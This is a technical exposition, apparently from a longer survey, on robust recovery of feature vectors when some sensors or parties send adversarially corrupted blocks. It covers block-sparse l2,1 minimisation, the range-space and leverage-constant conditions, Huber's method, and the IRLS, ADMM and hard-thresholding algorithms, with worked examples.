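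*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that recovering the state is NP-hard in general, even for linear systems, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. It also gives a fast method for systems in which at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each eigenvalue of A. An eigenvalue is the factor by which some pattern in the state grows or shrinks at each step. The method splits the state into parts, one for each eigenvalue, and takes a majority vote on each part among the sensors that observe it. When each eigenvalue has only one independent pattern, requiring 2s + 1 sensors per eigenvalue is no stricter than the 2s-removal test, so the fast method works whenever recovery is possible.

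The 2q rule counts a block as different even if the difference is tiny, but noisy readings from honest sensors never agree perfectly, so a tiny difference doesn't show that a sensor was attacked. Mishra and colleagues instead look for a group of sensors whose readings over a long period fit the state estimated from that group. If a system with p sensors passes the 2q-removal test, the average error of their method comes as close as desired to the error from the least informative set of p − q honest sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker can make its q sensors report only zeros, which provide no information.

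### Information that only one party holds

In the smartphone study, some volunteers ran on a treadmill with the phone lying next to them. Suppose the phone would have produced the same blocks if its owner had been sitting beside it. The clean vectors for running and sitting then differ only in the watch's block. A compromised watch can turn the clean vector for running into the one for sitting by sending the block for sitting while its wearer is running. The server cannot detect or correct the false block. If the watch sends nothing, the server cannot reconstruct the missing block either.

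The server never received the necessary information from anyone else, so a better algorithm would not solve this problem. The server could guess the most common value, but an attacker can choose to act when that guess is wrong.

If two parties report the same fact, the server can detect a disagreement but can't tell which report is false. If three report it, two honest parties can outvote a false one. When r parties report a fact independently, the server can recover it despite q corruptions only if r is greater than 2q. The total number of parties can therefore be misleading. Suppose nine sensors each measure a person's walking speed and a tenth measures heart rate. The server can recover the walking speed even if four of the nine sensors are corrupted, but it can't recover the heart rate if the tenth is. Applying the 2q rule to the whole vector would show only that this system tolerates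 no corruptions.

### What survives when exact recovery fails

Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, work out what can be recovered about a vector x when x cannot be recovered in full. They consider m measurements of n unknowns, y = Ax + e, where A is any known matrix and at most q entries of the error e are nonzero. They call a quantity robust if it has the same value for every x that could have produced the same measurements.

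Two such explanations differ by some vector z for which Az has at most 2q nonzero entries. A robust quantity cannot change when someone adds such a z, or a sum of such vectors, to the unknowns. The combinations of the unknowns with this property form what Halder and colleagues call the robust subspace. To find it, one can delete each possible set of 2q readings and keep only the combinations that the remaining readings determine in every case.

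In their main example, s is the average of three unknowns, t is the average of two others, and the five readings are

s, t, s + t, s, t.

At most one reading is false. If the two direct readings of s agree, they are correct. If they disagree, one of them is false, so both readings of t are correct. Subtracting t from the third reading then gives another value for s, which matches the correct direct reading. The same procedure works for t. The five original unknowns could not be recovered even without an attacker, because the readings contain only averages.

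Another of their examples has three readings of one unknown and two of another. With one false reading, the first unknown is robust and the second is not. A sum of unknowns can also be robust when the individual unknowns are not. Halder and colleagues tried to work out the delay on each link of a small computer network from total delays along several paths, when one of those totals might be false. The delays on two links were robust individually. The sum of the delays on three other links was also robust, but none of those three delays was robust by itself.

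They also proved that ℓ0 decoding recovers every robust quantity. Several choices of x may tie for the fewest disagreements with the readings, and some or all of them may be wrong. But each disagrees with at most q readings, as the true x does, so its difference from the true x changes at most 2q readings. Such differences don't affect robust quantities, so these have the correct value in every one of the solutions. The server still needs the robust subspace to determine which parts of its answer are reliable.

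A robust quantity can be any function of the unknowns, including the label that a classifier assigns. The server can predict the right label without being able to recover the feature vector, if every clean vector that could have produced the received blocks has that label. This is true for every attack on q parties when clean vectors with different labels always differ in more than 2q blocks, a weaker requirement than the one for exact recovery. In the treadmill example, a classifier that has to distinguish running from sitting does not meet the requirement, but one that only identifies the room could still be safe.

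Finding the robust subspace is NP-hard for arbitrary A, and the direct algorithm tries every set of 2q deletions. This difficulty matters less for small systems, since with ten parties and three corruptions there are only 210 ways to delete six parties.

Halder and colleagues proved that if the entries of A are independent random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, then with probability one the server can recover everything when q ≤ (m − n)/2 and nothing is robust when q is larger. This threshold is the same as for unknowns in general position. Nothing is robust above it because every random reading mixes all the unknowns, so no part of the information is better protected than the rest. In their numerical tests, 389 combinations of matrix shape and corruption level followed this pattern.

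"Nothing is robust" is a statement about all possible attacks, so a particular set of readings may still reveal something. In the five-sensor example, both explanations of (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) have x₁ = 0. But other attacks on two sensors would leave x₁ undetermined, so the server cannot rely on learning it.

The opposite extreme is a system in which each reading measures a single component of a signal. Halder and colleagues simulated a signal with 512 wave components and chose at random which component each reading measured. With q corrupted readings, a component is robust exactly when more than 2q readings measure it. With 140 readings and one corruption, only two components were robust. With 3,600 readings, or about seven per component, only one component was robust against eight corruptions and none against nine. Eight false readings could spoil only a few components at a time, but the attacker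 chooses which ones, so the server can guarantee recovery only of components with at least 17 readings.

### From single readings to blocks

Halder and colleagues study attacks on individual readings, but an attacker who controls a party can change its whole block. Their two main theorems also hold for blocks, because the proofs use only the positions of the nonzero entries. Every step still works if "delete 2q readings" becomes "delete everything from 2q parties" and ℓ0 decoding counts blocks instead of readings. The hardness result holds too, because the original problem is the special case in which every block has length one.

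The all-or-nothing threshold for Gaussian matrices does not carry over to block-sparse attacks. Suppose three parties each send three random linear combinations of four unknowns, and one party may send false values. Removing two parties leaves three numbers, which cannot determine four unknowns, so exact recovery fails. But the server can still recover one combination of the unknowns. The combinations that a single party can calculate from its own block form a three-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space, and three such subspaces in general position share exactly one line. Each party's block therefore determines the combination on that line, and the server can take a majority vote among the three values. Treating the attack as three false readings anywhere among the nine would miss this combination, because three exceeds the threshold of (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5, above which nothing is recoverable.

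The robust subspace also depends on linear measurements, and Halder and colleagues leave nonlinear models to future work. If the set of clean vectors is curved, the information that survives the perturbation need not form a subspace, and a combination that is robust near one clean vector may not be robust near another.

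## Recovery by minimising the sum of block lengths

When clean vectors lie in a known subspace, a server can avoid the slow search of ℓ0 decoding by minimising the total length of the false blocks instead of their number. Recovery then depends on how much clean vectors differ in each block, as well as on how many blocks differ.

Every vector in a subspace has the form l = Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z is a shorter list of unknowns. Party i's true block is Uᵢz, where Uᵢ contains the rows of U that belong to that party. For example, if five parties all send the same two-number embedding, z is that embedding and each Uᵢ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The server has U and receives h = Uz + e. The attacker can change h but not U.

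### Why least squares fails

Least squares chooses the z that minimises the sum of the squared lengths of the residuals hᵢ − Uᵢz. The resulting vector Uz is the point of the subspace nearest to h. To find it, the server multiplies h by the projection matrix P_U = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ. Projection leaves the true vector l* unchanged because l* is already in the subspace, so

P_U h = l* + P_U e.

The feature-flipping attack exploits the error P_U e. Liu and colleagues point out that this error grows in proportion to the perturbation, even if the server has the exact subspace.

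Suppose all five parties should send (1, 2), but one sends (101, 2). Projection replaces every block with the average, (21, 2), which adds a fifth of the false party's error to each of the four correct blocks. An attacker who knows the true embedding can move the average anywhere, because changing one block by 5w moves the average by w.

Least squares chooses the average over the true answer because it squares the residual lengths. At the true answer, the only nonzero residual has length 100, so the sum of squares is 10,000. At the average, one residual has length 80 and four have length 20, so the sum is 6,400 + 1,600 = 8,000. Least squares therefore favours several moderate errors over one large error, although block sparsity makes the single large error the better explanation.

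### From counting blocks to adding their lengths

The ℓ2,1 method minimises the sum of the lengths without squaring them:

‖h₁ − U₁z‖ + ‖h₂ − U₂z‖ + … + ‖h_M − U_M z‖.

In the example, this cost is 100 at (1, 2) and 80 + 4 × 20 = 160 at (21, 2). If the estimate moves a distance t away from (1, 2) in any direction, the residuals of the four uncorrupted blocks add 4t to the cost, while the false block's residual falls by at most t. The minimum is therefore exactly at (1, 2), however far away the false block is.

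Kekatos and Giannakis derive this method from block counting. If no residual is longer than 1, the sum of the lengths is the largest convex function that never exceeds the number of nonzero residuals. A different cap on the lengths would rescale the sum without moving its minimum. The sum is the closest convex substitute for the count, but the two can have minima in different places. They also prove that the counting problem is NP-hard, so the minima are unlikely to coincide for every subspace.

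The server could also ignore the blocks and minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the residual entries. For the five equal embeddings, this ℓ1 method gives the median of each coordinate, which is again (1, 2). But suppose party 1 should send (z, z, z, z), parties 2 and 3 should each send the single number 1.5z, and the true value of z is 1. If party 1 sends four zeros, the ℓ1 sum is 4 at z = 1 and 3 at z = 0, so the ℓ1 method gives the wrong value. The ℓ2,1 sum is 2 at z = 1 and 3 at z = 0, so the ℓ2,1 method gives the right value. If party 1 should instead send 5z and the other two should each send (z, z, z, z), only the ℓ1 method recovers z when party 1 sends a false value.

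In simulations by Kekatos and Giannakis, the ℓ2,1 method distinguished reliable from unreliable sensors more accurately than ℓ1 did. Each of the 16 reliable or unreliable sensors sent four numbers. Those from reliable sensors were random combinations of 20 unknowns, and those from unreliable sensors were unrelated random numbers. With 12 reliable sensors, ℓ2,1 classified 99.6% of the sensors correctly and ℓ1 classified 94.6%. With ten, the figures were 67.4% and 46.3%. Least squares left a nonzero residual at every sensor and so classified them all as unreliable, which was correct for 25% of the sensors in the first case and 37.5% in the second.

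Coordinated false readings would do more damage than these random ones. With six of the 16 sensors false, the 2q rule requires that any four sensors, those left after removing 12, determine all 20 unknowns. Four sensors supply only 16 numbers, so a coordinated attack on six sensors could defeat any method.

### Robust regression and compressed sensing as one problem

As in Candes and Tao's method, the server can also solve for the perturbation directly, by multiplying h by a matrix F for which Fx = 0 exactly when x is in the clean subspace:

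Fh = FUz + Fe = Fe.

For the five equal embeddings, F can subtract the last party's block from each of the other four. This gives eight equations in the ten unknown entries of e. If the first party sent (101, 2), the first subtraction gives (100, 0) and the other three give (0, 0). Every solution has (100, 0) + c in the first block and c in each of the other four, for some pair of numbers c. Setting c = (0, 0) gives the true perturbation, which has one nonzero block and an ℓ2,1 norm of 100. Setting c = (−100, 0) gives a solution in which the first party is honest and the other four are false, with a norm of 400.

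This is a compressed-sensing problem with fewer equations than unknowns and a block-sparse solution. It has the same answer as the regression problem. A vector x satisfies Fx = Fh exactly when it differs from h by a vector in the clean subspace, so that x = h − Uz for some z. Minimising the ℓ2,1 norm over all such x is therefore the same as minimising the sum of residual lengths over all z. After finding x, the server subtracts it from h to get the clean vector.

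Candes and Tao proved the equivalence for errors in individual entries, where the norm is ℓ1. Eldar and Mishali, among others, then replaced ℓ1 with ℓ2,1 for block-sparse signals. Kekatos and Giannakis applied the block version to unreliable sensors.

The equivalence also explains how extra readings help. Suppose ten parties each send 32 numbers and clean vectors form a subspace of 128 dimensions. The regression problem then has 320 readings and 128 unknowns, and the matching compressed-sensing problem has 320 unknown errors and 320 − 128 = 192 equations. Each reading beyond the minimum of 128 needed to determine z adds one equation that the errors must satisfy.

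### When the minimum is the true vector

Let v be the difference between two clean vectors, which here can be any nonzero vector in the subspace. Kekatos and Giannakis prove that ℓ2,1 minimisation recovers the true vector from every corruption of up to q blocks if and only if

Σ_{i∉B} ‖vᵢ‖ > Σ_{i∈B} ‖vᵢ‖

for every such v and every set B of q blocks. In other words, whichever q blocks the attacker controls, any two clean vectors must differ by a greater total length in the remaining blocks than in those q. This is the range-space condition, named after the range of U, the set of all vectors Uz.

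The proof that the condition is sufficient needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose the false blocks are in B, and compare the true vector l* with another clean vector, l* + v. In each honest block, the residual grows from zero to ‖vᵢ‖. In each false block, it changes from ‖eᵢ‖ to ‖eᵢ − vᵢ‖, which is at least ‖eᵢ‖ − ‖vᵢ‖. Moving from l* to l* + v therefore changes the cost by at least

Σ_{i∉B} ‖vᵢ‖ − Σ_{i∈B} ‖vᵢ‖,

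which is positive. Every other clean vector has a higher cost than l*. The size of e does not appear in the difference, so the result covers attacks of any size.

The condition is also necessary, because any v and B that violate it give the attacker a successful attack. The parties in B send the blocks of l* + v and the others send the blocks of l*. The objective at l* is the sum of ‖vᵢ‖ over B, and the objective at l* + v is the sum over the other blocks, which is no larger. Minimising the objective then returns the false vector or leaves the two tied. Any multiple of v also violates the condition, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

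The corrupted parties thus do the most harm by agreeing on one plausible false vector. *Sharp non-asymptotic performance bounds for ℓ1 and Huber robust regression estimators* (Flores, 2014) uses the same construction for single readings and concludes that the hardest case for ℓ1 regression is a group of readings that follows a different linear relation from the rest.

Any subspace that meets the range-space condition also satisfies the 2q rule. If some nonzero v in the subspace had at most 2q nonzero blocks, one could split those blocks into two groups of at most q. The condition would then require each group to have a larger sum of block lengths than the other, which is impossible. The converse is false, so ℓ2,1 minimisation can fail where minimising the number of nonzero blocks succeeds.

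Liu and colleagues note that if the set of vulnerable parties is known, the inequality has to hold only for that set, although the server need not know the set to carry out the minimisation. Kekatos and Giannakis add that the condition remains sufficient if the server has further information about the unknowns, such as that they cannot be negative. Such information only removes some of the alternatives to the true clean vector. The same triangle-inequality argument works for a curved clean set, with v as the difference between any two points on it.

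### The leverage constant

The leverage constant c_q measures how comfortably a subspace meets the condition. For each nonzero clean difference v and each set B of q blocks, calculate the share of the total length that lies outside B:

Σ_{i∉B} ‖vᵢ‖ / Σ_{all i} ‖vᵢ‖.

The smallest possible share is c_q. The range-space condition holds exactly when c_q is greater than one half. Flores introduced the constant for single readings, and *Supplemental Material for CoPur* extends it to blocks. If some blocks are missing, both sums include only the blocks that arrived.

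The constant is 1 when q is zero, and it falls or stays the same with each additional corrupted block. For five parties that send the same embedding, it is 4/5 for one corruption, 3/5 for two and 2/5 for three, so the ℓ2,1 method can correct two, as many as counting can. If one party's block is missing, the constant is 3/4 for one corruption and exactly 1/2 for two, so the server can correct only one.

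The two methods also tolerate equally many corruptions in the earlier system whose sensors report

x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, x₁ + 2x₂.

The worst case is when both unknowns change by the same amount. A change of 1 in each alters the readings by (1, 1, 2, 0, 3). The last sensor accounts for three sevenths of the total, so c₁ = 4/7. This is above one half, so ℓ1 minimisation corrects any single false reading.

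For single readings, one can find the worst case by checking a finite list of directions. With k unknowns in general position, the worst case always occurs where k − 1 of the readings do not change, which leaves five directions to check in this example. The list grows very quickly for larger systems, and Kekatos and Giannakis consider their condition impossible to check in practice. *Minimum Sum of Distances Estimator*, by Sharon, Wright and Ma, presents an algorithm that computes how many false readings ℓ1 regression can tolerate for any given matrix. Liu and colleagues leave the extension to blocks for future work. The finite list does not carry over directly to blocks, because the Euclidean length of a block does not change linearly with v.

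A partial check is still useful because any clean difference the server tries gives an upper bound on c_q. If one of them has at most half of its length outside some set of q blocks, the server has found an attack that works. But failing to find such a difference does not prove that the system is safe.

### A case where counting succeeds and ℓ1 fails

Suppose five sensors measure one quantity z, but the first is ten times as sensitive as the others. Their gains are (10, 1, 1, 1, 1), so if z = 1 the correct readings are also (10, 1, 1, 1, 1). An attacker sets the first reading to 0, and the server receives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1).

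Counting gives the right answer easily. The value z = 1 disagrees with one reading, z = 0 disagrees with four, and any other value disagrees with all five. Any two clean vectors differ in all five readings, so counting could correct two false sensors. The ℓ1 cost, however, is

10|z| + 4|1 − z|.

The sum of block lengths equals 10 at the true value and 4 at zero, where it is smallest. The first sensor accounts for 10/14 of every clean difference, so the leverage constant is 4/14, well below one half. Least squares also fails, with an estimate of about 0.04.

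The server can repair this by dividing the first reading by its gain:

| Readings | Cost at z = 1 | Cost at z = 0 | Leverage constant for one false sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 4 | 4/14 |
| first reading divided by 10 | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

Rescaling stops one sensor from outweighing the other four together. The five sensors are then equivalent to five copies of the same reading, and the ℓ1 method can correct two false ones. The server could get the same result by keeping the original readings and giving the first residual a weight of one tenth. Rescaling has no effect on counting, because it does not change which readings are false.

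When the clean subspace is a line and every party's block varies along it, rescaling the blocks to equal length lets ℓ2,1 minimisation tolerate as many corrupted blocks as minimising the number of nonzero blocks does. In a larger subspace, a block may change a lot in one direction and very little in another, so one scale factor per block cannot balance the blocks in every direction.

Rescaling can also reduce accuracy. If all five sensors have the same amount of noise, the first gives the most precise estimate of z when it is not under attack, and reducing its weight loses some of that precision. The reduced weight may still be preferable when attacks are expected, since a sensor with more influence than all the others together can determine the result alone.

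Halder and colleagues proved that ℓ0 decoding recovers every quantity that corruption leaves determined. This example also shows that their result does not extend to convex methods. With one or two false sensors, z remains determined, but ℓ1 minimisation on the original readings returns the wrong value.

### How much the substitution costs for random subspaces

Many guarantees in compressed sensing use random matrices. Candes and Tao based theirs on the restricted isometry property, which says that F almost preserves the length of every vector with few nonzero entries. Two different sparse error vectors e therefore cannot give the same Fe. To show that ℓ1 minimisation finds the right vector, they needed a condition they describe as roughly three times as strict as the one for uniqueness. Eldar and Mishali developed a version of the property for block-sparse vectors. These conditions are sufficient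 but not necessary, so a subspace can fail them and still allow recovery.

Kekatos and Giannakis worked from the range-space condition instead. Let γ be the number of unknowns divided by the total number of received numbers. If the entries of U are independent normal random numbers and the blocks are long enough, ℓ2,1 minimisation succeeds with high probability in large systems when the corrupted fraction is below (1 − √γ)/2. A counting argument allows a corrupted fraction of up to (1 − γ)/2.

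| | Two received numbers per unknown | Four received numbers per unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Candes and Tao's guarantee, single readings | 0.023% | 0.036% |
| Candes and Tao's experiments, single readings | about 17% | about 34% |
| Kekatos and Giannakis's guarantee, long blocks | 14.6% | 25% |
| Limit for counting | 25% | 37.5% |

Candes and Tao called their bounds overly pessimistic, and their experiments support this. But the experimental percentages might not hold against the worst attack.

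For ten parties that each send 32 numbers, with a clean subspace of 128 dimensions, γ is 0.4. By the counting argument, up to three false parties can be corrected, while the ℓ2,1 threshold is about 18% of the parties, which allows only one. Kekatos and Giannakis's theorem does not guarantee recovery even then, because with one false party it requires blocks of at least 71 numbers, and these have 32. The method may do better in practice.

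Dai, Diao and Wang (2025), in *The exact group-sparse recovery for block diagonal matrices with subexponential entries*, study a more structured kind of measurement. Their matrix consists of L independent random matrices placed along a diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. This arrangement occurs when each device measures only its own part of a signal. Suppose each small matrix has d columns, the signal has at most s nonzero groups, and no group has more than g entries. ℓ2,1 minimisation then recovers the signal with high probability if each small matrix has at least a constant times

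gLs log(dL/(gs))

rows. The random entries may take extreme values more often than normal random numbers do.

This bound removes a factor of log² s from an earlier bound by Koep and colleagues, who had conjectured that the factor was unnecessary. But it adds a factor of L, so it improves on the earlier bound only when the number of small matrices is modest. With a single matrix and groups of one entry, it matches the best possible rate for ordinary sparse signals.

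Flores objects to treating the matrix as something the analyst can choose. In locating an earthquake, for example, the seismic stations are already in place, so a theorem about adding more and more randomly placed stations is of little use. A server that receives features from particular sensors cannot choose its matrix either. Random-matrix theorems indicate how much redundancy might be enough, but only the leverage constant of the server's own U shows whether a given number of false parties is safe.

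### When honest blocks contain small errors

The results on exact recovery assume that uncorrupted blocks are perfectly accurate, an assumption Flores says "would horrify any statistician". With noise, an uncorrupted block is hᵢ = lᵢ* + nᵢ, where the noise nᵢ is small. The server can then aim only for a recovery error that stays small when the noise is small, whatever the attacker sends.

The leverage constant controls this error too. Let η be the total length of the noise in the honest blocks, and let v be the difference between the ℓ2,1 estimate and the true vector. The cost at the true vector is η plus the lengths of the false blocks' errors. By the triangle inequality, the cost at the estimate is at least

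Σ_{i∉B} ‖vᵢ‖ − η + Σ_{i∈B} ‖eᵢ‖ − Σ_{i∈B} ‖vᵢ‖.

The estimate minimises the cost, so this expression cannot exceed the cost at the true vector. Cancelling the false blocks' errors leaves

Σ_{i∉B} ‖vᵢ‖ − Σ_{i∈B} ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ 2η.

The left side is at least 2c_q − 1 times the total length of v. It follows that

Σ_{all i} ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ 2η / (2c_q − 1).

Flores proves a slightly sharper bound with the same denominator for single readings.

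Suppose five parties should send the same embedding, but one sends a false one, and each honest block has noise of length 0.1. Then η = 0.4 and c₁ = 0.8, so the total error is at most 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33. This total is split equally across five blocks, so the estimated embedding is within 0.27 of the true one. If two parties send false embeddings, η = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.6, and the bound on the embedding's error rises to 0.6. The bound grows without limit as the constant approaches one half, so a system that only just meets the condition is very sensitive to noise. Sharon and colleagues show that noise does not change the number of false readings at which ℓ1 regression breaks down.

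*Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming* (Candès and Randall, 2006) gives a stronger result for suitable coding matrices. When every entry has a small error and some also have large, arbitrary errors, its two convex methods are nearly as accurate as if the large errors were absent. Flores notes that the analysis covers only random normal matrices with orthonormal columns (perpendicular columns of length one), so it does not apply to every fixed set of sensors.

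Minimising the sum of lengths is not the best way to average out ordinary noise. Least squares does that better, but it fails under attack. Huber's method, a standard tool of robust statistics, combines the two by squaring small residuals and letting the cost of large ones grow only in proportion to their size. Kekatos and Giannakis apply it to whole blocks. A residual of length r has the cost

r²/2 if r ≤ λ, and λr − λ²/2 if r > λ.

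The threshold λ separates ordinary noise from suspected corruption. A very large λ gives least squares, while a λ close to zero gives the ℓ2,1 method. If each number in a block of d numbers has noise with standard deviation σ, the suggested value of λ is about 1.34σ√d.

With a positive λ, the method no longer recovers the true vector exactly, even when the honest blocks contain no noise. In the example with one party sending (101, 2), setting λ = 1 gives (1.25, 2). The false block pulls the estimate with a constant strength of 1, and the four honest blocks balance this pull once the estimate has moved by 0.25. The result would be the same if the false block were a million units away, so the attacker can cause a small error but cannot increase it by sending larger numbers.

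Flores simulated 512 noisy readings of 128 unknowns and found Huber's method more accurate than ℓ1 in every case. Least squares was more accurate than Huber's method only when fewer than 5% of the readings had additional, moderate errors. When the false readings were very large and all consistent with the same wrong answer, Huber's method failed when about 30% of the readings were false. Counting could in principle tolerate 37.5% false readings in a system of this size if there were no noise.

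Noise also makes false parties harder to identify. In another of Kekatos and Giannakis's simulations, each of 32 sensors sent eight numbers about 80 unknowns, and 24 of the sensors were reliable but noisy. Their block version of Huber's method classified 79.6% of the sensors correctly, compared with 36.0% for the version that treats each number separately. The ℓ2,1 method classified 25.1% correctly, about the same as labelling every sensor unreliable. This was partly because the test treated any sensor with a residual longer than 0.0001 as corrupted, and noise puts almost every honest sensor above that limit. A server using the ℓ2,1 method on noisy data therefore needs a threshold based on the expected noise.

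If the noise is correlated across sensors, statisticians usually transform the data to make the noise independent. The transformation mixes the blocks, so one false block can affect all the transformed readings. Kekatos and Giannakis handle this by including the false blocks as separate unknowns and applying the transformation to them as well. These unknowns remain block-sparse even though the transformed readings are mixed. In their simulations, this approach had a larger advantage over methods that ignore the blocks when the noise was strongly correlated than when it was independent.

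## Algorithms that compute the recovery

The main recovery algorithms alternate between fitting a clean vector Uz to the received blocks and using the residuals hᵢ − Uᵢz to decide how much each block counts in the next fit. Reweighted least squares gives blocks with large residuals less weight. Soft-thresholding attributes most of a large residual to the attacker and subtracts it. Hard thresholding drops the blocks with the largest residuals. The first two methods minimise the ℓ2,1 norm or a similar function, while hard thresholding works directly on the counting problem and can converge to a suboptimal solution.

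### Iteratively reweighted least squares

Least squares adds up squared residual lengths. Dividing each square by the length itself would give the ℓ2,1 cost, but the lengths depend on the answer. The algorithm therefore uses the lengths from the previous round:

wᵢ = 1/‖hᵢ − Uᵢz‖, then z ← the minimiser of Σ wᵢ‖hᵢ − Uᵢz‖².

In the example where four parties send (1, 2) and one sends (101, 2), equal weights give the average, (21, 2). The false block's residual has length 80 and the others have length 20, so their new weights are 1/80 and 1/20. The first coordinate of the weighted average is then 6.88, and later rounds give 2.54, 1.39, 1.10 and 1.02. If the estimate is off by t, the next one is off by 100t/(400 − 3t), which is about t/4 when t is small. If two of the five parties sent (101, 2), each round would remove only about a third of the remaining error.

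The ℓ2,1 objective never rises from one round to the next, because each round minimises a sum of upper bounds that equals the objective at the current estimate. Each bound uses the fact that a length r is at most (r²/a + a)/2 for any positive number a, with equality when a = r.

A residual of exactly zero would give an infinite weight, so programs replace any residual length below a small number ε with ε. If ε stays fixed, the result is slightly wrong. With ε = 1, the example settles at 1.25 instead of 1. Huber's method with a threshold of 1 also gives 1.25. Peng, Kümmerle and Vidal (2022), in *Global Linear and Local Superlinear Convergence of IRLS for Non-Smooth Robust Regression*, shrink ε as the fit improves. After each round, they add up all but the α largest residuals and divide by the number of readings. If the result is smaller than ε, it becomes the new ε. The user has to choose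 α, ideally the number of false readings, but too large a value does little harm.

For single readings, Peng and colleagues proved that this version converges to the true answer from any starting point, and that a bound on the excess objective value shrinks by a fixed factor each round. They require the false readings' share of any clean difference to be less than three quarters of the correct readings' share, which means a leverage constant above 4/7. This is slightly stricter than the range-space condition. The earlier system with readings x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ has a constant of exactly 4/7, so the theorem does not cover it, although the ℓ1 minimum is correct there.

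The method converges much faster than guaranteed. With five readings of one quantity, one of them false, each round reduces the error bound by about 1% and the actual error by three quarters. In tests with 1,000 readings, 200 of them false, the method typically converged in about 30 rounds.

Each round solves a weighted least-squares problem, which takes roughly Nk² multiplications for N received numbers and k unknowns. If ten parties each send 32 numbers and the clean subspace has 128 dimensions, each round takes about five million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

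Peng and colleagues also tried weights that fall faster as the residual grows, which amounts to minimising the sum of |r|ᵖ with p below 1. This sum is closer to a count of the nonzero residuals, but it is no longer convex. On a regression problem with partly shuffled data, their method with p = 0.1 was more accurate and about 30 times faster than the commercial solver Gurobi, which was solving the ℓ1 version. The proof for p below 1 requires a starting point near the answer, and the method can fail without one. For the five sensors with gains (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) and readings (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), the sum with p = 0.1 is about 1.26 at the true value z = 1 and 4 at z = 0, so the true value now has the lower sum. But when reweighting starts from the least-squares estimate of 0.04, the estimate moves towards 0 and stays there.

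### Block soft-thresholding

A second approach treats the perturbation e as an unknown and minimises

½‖h − Uz − e‖² + λ Σ‖eᵢ‖

over both z and e. If e is fixed, the best z is the least-squares fit to h − e. If z is fixed, the blocks separate, and each eᵢ has to balance its distance from the residual rᵢ = hᵢ − Uᵢz against its own length. Among all vectors of length t, the closest to rᵢ points in the same direction, so only t remains to be chosen. The cost is then

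½(‖rᵢ‖ − t)² + λt,

which is smallest at t = ‖rᵢ‖ − λ, or at t = 0 if that is negative. The solution is

eᵢ = max(0, 1 − λ/‖rᵢ‖) rᵢ.

This is block soft-thresholding, which shortens each residual block by λ and sets blocks shorter than λ to zero. With λ = 1, the residual (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), while (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0). Thresholding each number separately would turn (3, 4) into (2, 3) and change its direction.

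Substituting the best e back into the cost gives the block version of Huber's method from the previous section, so alternating between the two steps computes that method's estimate. The alternation is slow when λ is small. In the five-party example with λ = 1, the estimate starts at 21 and falls by only 0.6 a round until it is close to its final value of 1.25. With λ = 10, it falls by 6 a round but ends at 3.5.

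Splitting methods remove this trade-off. The best known, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), minimises Σ‖eᵢ‖ subject to the exact equation h = Uz + e. It keeps a running total y of how far the equation has failed so far, and repeats three updates:

1. e ← h − Uz + y, with each block soft-thresholded by κ
2. z ← the least-squares fit to h − e + y
3. y ← y + h − Uz − e

When the updates stop changing anything, the equation holds exactly and z minimises the ℓ2,1 objective. The threshold κ affects the speed but not the answer, and the method converges for any positive κ.

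The least-squares step uses the same matrix U every time, without weights, so the server can prepare the calculation once. After that, each round for the ten-party system takes about 80,000 multiplications instead of five million, but the method may need many more rounds. Peng and colleagues note that methods of this kind, which use only slopes and simple steps such as thresholding, usually lack a guarantee that the error shrinks by a fixed factor each round.

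### Hard thresholding

Legendre recommended in 1805 that astronomers discard the equations with inadmissibly large errors and solve the rest again. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, turned this into an algorithm called TORRENT and analysed when it works. For blocks, it fits z by least squares, ranks the blocks by residual length, drops the q longest and refits. It then ranks all the blocks again, so a block dropped in one round can return in the next. The first coordinate of the estimate in the five-party example shows how differently the three families behave:

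| Round | Reweighting | ADMM, κ = 10 | Hard thresholding, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 6.88 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 1 |

Hard thresholding finishes in one round because the false block has the longest residual after the first fit, but this is not always the case. Suppose the true readings in the system with two unknowns are (3, 1, 4, 2, 5), and the attacker changes the last from 5 to 13. Least squares gives x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, with residuals −1, −2, −3, 1 and 3. The correct third sensor and the false fifth one have residuals of equal size. If the algorithm drops the third, its residual grows in the next fit (−4.2, against 1.4 for the false sensor), so the algorithm drops it again in every later round. Minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers (3, 1) here.

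Bhatia and colleagues' guarantee excludes such cases. For a set S of readings, let U_S be the corresponding rows of U. The eigenvalues of U_SᵀU_S measure how strongly those readings respond to changes in the unknowns. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue over all sets small enough to drop, and λ the smallest over all sets that could remain. If

(1 + √2) Λ/λ < 1,

the algorithm converges to the true answer, with an error bound that falls by a fixed factor each round. The proof compares sums of squares over sets of readings, so it also works for sets of blocks. Five copies of the same embedding meet the condition with q = 1, since 2.41 × 1/4 ≈ 0.6. With q = 2 the value is 2.41 × 2/3 ≈ 1.6 and the guarantee no longer applies, although ℓ2,1 minimisation can correct two false blocks.

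For random normal readings, the proof holds when the fraction of false readings is below 1/65, about 1.5%. A server with ten parties cannot use that result, because a single party is 10% of the blocks. If the honest readings also contain noise, the error is at most a constant times the typical size of the noise.

In experiments with random corruptions, TORRENT did far better than its guarantee. On a problem with 50,000 unknowns and 40% of the readings corrupted, a variant that replaces some full least-squares fits with quicker gradient steps was more than 20 times faster than the best ℓ1 solver. TORRENT also became more accurate as the corruptions grew in magnitude, because larger errors are easier to detect. An attacker would therefore do better with moderate errors that the first fit partly absorbs.

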